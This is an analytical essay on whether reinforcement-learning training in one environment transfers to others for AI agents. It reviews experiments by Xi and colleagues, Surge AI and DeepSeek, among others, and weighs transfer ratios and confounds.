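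Training in one environment can also hurt performance in another. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues say this is because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and a model that comes to rely on the list does badly without it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 13 points. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each test task, which reduces random variation in testing but not in training, so the result for any single pair of environments deserves less confidence than the overall pattern.

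Transfer also depends on the test environment. Nearly all kinds of training helped with TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little outside knowledge, but few helped much with ALFWorld. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives an unprepared model no hint of what went wrong.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments, one after another. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only on TextCraft, and lost only 0.2 points in WebShop. Models mostly kept their earlier skills, though longer sequences of environments caused some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. A developer can apparently keep adding environments with little loss of earlier skills, which makes it more attractive to buy environments that cover a wide range of tasks.

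Training in a second environment didn't reliably improve transfer to the remaining three. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. With so few environments, which ones the model trained in, and in what order, mattered more than whether there were one or two. The final experiments used all five environments for training, which left none to test broader transfer.

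A frontier model might show more transfer than these small models because it has already learned more that could connect one environment with another. The 7B model's ratio was barely higher than the 3B model's, but both models are tiny by commercial standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### A vendor's test on a larger model

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), who work for the environment vendor Surge AI, found a much higher ratio with a much larger model. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, they trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion weights, in a simulation of customer support at a fictional computer parts seller.

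The simulated company has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and the model can use 23 tools to search or change them. A typical task is to check whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement and work out the new price. GLM 4.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 training tasks. A second model judged each final answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met. On 150 tasks kept out of training, GLM 4.6 met every criterion 25.4% of the time before training and 36.8% afterwards.

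The held-out tasks come from the same simulated company, so the gain on them measures improvement in the trained environment. Surge also ran four tests made by other organisations.

| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Calls one software function | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| BFCL Parallel | Calls several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.40 |
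| τ²-Bench Retail | Serves a shop's customers | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| Toolathlon | Completes long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 0.60 |

The average gain is 5.2 points, for a ratio of 0.45. The τ²-Bench result is the least surprising, since that benchmark also involves customer service for a retailer. The Toolathlon result is more impressive because the benchmark's 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments. The trained model solved about seven more of them per run. It also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three of its runs, compared with 10 before training.

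Some of this improvement probably came from a general habit of checking further before answering. The average number of turns per Toolathlon task rose from 27.9 to 33.2, and Mehta and colleagues found that the trained model was better at carrying out steps in the right order and applying time limits. Optimists expect environments to teach skills like these, which are useful in many jobs.

But all four outside tests, like the training tasks, require a model to call tools correctly, and the experiment didn't include a model trained for the same length of time in a different environment. Any reasonable practice with tools might have produced the same gains. Surge credits the gains to the realism and variety of its simulation, but it didn't train a model on a cruder version for comparison and lists that experiment as future work. It also says the Toolathlon gains were broadest in categories whose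 tasks are structured like its own, but readers can't check this because it reports category scores only for the trained model.

The ratio of 0.45 isn't directly comparable with the 0.08 from Xi and colleagues either. Surge stopped after one pass through its tasks, when the model still failed most of the held-out ones. Xi and colleagues' models went from 13% or 27% to about 92% in ALFWorld. If a model learns general habits early and an environment's quirks later, its ratio will fall as training continues even though the habits remain, so transfer would look better after a short run than after a long one.

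Surge has a commercial interest in showing that one of its products improves a model everywhere. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that practice in one environment can teach a large model something useful in others.

### Code, search and everyday tools at DeepSeek

The most relevant negative result comes from DeepSeek, which trained a very large model and had no environments to sell. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, count four sets of training tasks:

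| Kind of task | Tasks | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | Real repositories |
| Calculation and data work in a code notebook | 5,908 | Real notebook |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

An AI agent built the general environments with little human help. It collected data, for instance on hotels and restaurants, and wrote tools for looking things up. It wrote a simple task with a solution and a grader, then made the task harder step by step. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip in which no hotel, restaurant or attraction repeats and the spending limit for meals depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan is difficult, but a program can check one easily. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

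To test transfer, Liu and colleagues took a version of the model that had learned from worked examples but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it on the synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three outside tests of tool use, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search did no better on those tests than the version with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published the scores as curves on a graph and did not report the gain on the trained tasks, so we can't calculate the ratio of outside gains to trained gains.

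Practice on code and search did not help with booking systems and databases, which is a serious problem for the view that transfer is already broad. Code and search both involve long sequences of actions with tools, so one might have expected habits such as checking results to carry over. The result also gives a laboratory a good reason to acquire environments for office work, even if it already has plenty for code.

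The reason the synthetic tasks worked is less clear. They were much more varied than code or search tasks, which fits the breadth hypothesis, but they also had nearly the same form as the tests, in which a model receives a list of functions and must call them in the right order. DeepSeek says that its training didn't include the environments and tools in these tests, so this was transfer, but it may have been fairly narrow. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the code-and-search model was an earlier release, not a copy trained for the comparison.

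DeepSeek's results also suggest that a developer can get useful variety without paying a vendor for each environment. Its synthetic tasks weren't trivial, since on a sample of 50, GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time on a single attempt and DeepSeek's earlier model only 12%. A laboratory that pays experts $2,000 a task presumably wants something that a program that generates tasks can't yet produce.

### Increasing the number of environments

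The breadth hypothesis predicts that transfer improves as a developer adds environments. *RLVE* (2025) tests this with automatically graded reasoning problems. It trained four models on collections of environments of different sizes, with the same set-up each time, and tested them on 50 environments held out of training. Every model did better on the held-out environments when it was trained on a larger collection.

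Each of these environments can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the smaller collections didn't run out of material. This is good evidence that a greater variety of environments can help when more problems from the same environments don't. But the environments exercise reasoning skills, not the use of office software, and solving puzzles is quite different from working with a sales database.

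*EnvFactory* (2026) compares tool-using models trained on collections of 50, 75 and 85 synthetic environments. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Scores on a separate test of multi-step function calling rose with each increase in the number of environments. The paper describes diminishing returns because the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. That is a weak argument, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would have helped two and a half times as much even if every environment had contributed equally.

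The larger collections probably contained more tasks as well, so the gains might come partly from extra practice. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) controls for this by fixing the total at 7,680 training samples, regardless of how many environments supply them. It tests on 30 environments held out from a pool of 200, and argues that the choice of environments matters as well as their number.

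*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) provides some evidence that training on more varied coding problems helps a model in other subjects. One copy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Another trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments, which included predicting a program's behaviour and searching for inputs that break it. The second copy did better on mathematics tests despite training on fewer problems. But the two sets of problems also differed in origin, so the synthetic ones may simply have been closer to mathematics.

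A model's size may limit how much it gains from training on varied environments. In *EnvScaler* (2026), training on worked examples from synthetic environments helped models of every size, but further gains from reinforcement learning depended more on the model. The paper found that small models explored less well and learned poorer strategies, which transferred poorly to new environments. If size is a limit, experiments on small models understate the transfer that a frontier laboratory would see. Nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model.

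### What the published counts include

Comparing these collections by size is unreliable because researchers count different things. Among the synthetic collections for which Zhang and colleagues compiled statistics, the average environment has about 127 lines of code in one, 863 in EnvScaler's and 4,557 in a collection of simulated websites. They warn that lines of code don't measure scientific complexity, but an environment 36 times as long as another probably doesn't give a model the same practice.

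The number of environments can also grow quickly when they share parts. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds each environment by combining services from a library, and treats every combination as a new environment. A library of 20 services yields 1,140 sets of three. The model still has only 20 services to learn, although combining them may be a valuable skill in itself.

At the other extreme, a huge collection can consist of a single kind of work. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for turning software repositories into coding environments by the million. Training in these environments raised one Qwen3 model's score from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a test of bug fixing in several programming languages. The peak slightly overstates the gain, and the test covers the same occupation as the training, so the model could still be no better at other work, such as accounting.

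### Variety or coverage

In experiments that vary the number of training environments, scores on held-out environments can rise even if transfer gets no broader, which matters a great deal for interpreting the laboratories' purchases. When researchers choose the held-out environments at random from a larger pool, many will closely resemble a training environment, and a bigger training set makes such a match more likely.

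Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool contains 20 equally common families of environment, and that training on one environment adds 20 points on others in its family and nothing elsewhere. A random training set of 10 environments will include a relative of a given held-out environment about 40% of the time, so the average held-out gain will be about 8 points. With 100 training environments, the chance exceeds 99% and the gain is almost 20 points. The gain grows only because the larger set covers more families, but a graph of these results would look like strong support for the breadth hypothesis.

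This may explain part of the improvement in *RLVE*, and it could affect any test that draws its held-out environments at random from the training pool. Tests made by other organisations, such as those DeepSeek and Surge used, are less likely to have this problem, though a large synthetic collection may still contain something similar to them.

Researchers could withhold a whole category of work from training and use it to test transfer. *Agent-World* (2026) sorts its synthetic environments under 20 broad categories, 50 narrower ones and more than 2,000 narrower still. If a developer trained on 19 of the broad categories, and scores on the twentieth rose with the number of training environments, that would be much better evidence that variety itself broadens transfer.

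### How far the results favour each view

The evidence best supports the view that training in a single environment transfers narrowly. Xi and colleagues found an average ratio below 0.1, and DeepSeek found that practising code and search did not improve general tool use. Surge's ratio was higher, at 0.45, but all of its tests involve tools, and one involves nearly the same job as the training. None of these experiments shows that practice in one occupation makes a model competent in a very different one.

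The published tests do show some transfer to tasks the models hadn't practised. Training on searching for answers helped with shopping, and training on customer support helped with a range of longer tasks. The models seem to have carried over ways of working, such as writing a good query or continuing until the task was done, which they can use wherever the tools are similar.

The evidence that variety broadens transfer is promising but weaker. *RLVE* and *EnvFactory* both found that performance improved as their collections of environments grew, and Alibaba has reported a similar result for its Qwen3.5 model. In each case, some of the gain could have come from training tasks that more closely resembled the test. Training on DeepSeek's synthetic tasks improved tool use far more than training on code and search did, but the synthetic tasks differed in form as well as variety.

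Even at the more hopeful transfer ratio of 0.45, a laboratory has a reason to buy more environments. If practice adds 40 points on trained tasks, extending coverage by ten percentage points raises the average over all tasks by 2.2 points at that ratio, compared with about 3.7 points at 0.08. A laboratory with valuable customers might gladly pay for either gain.
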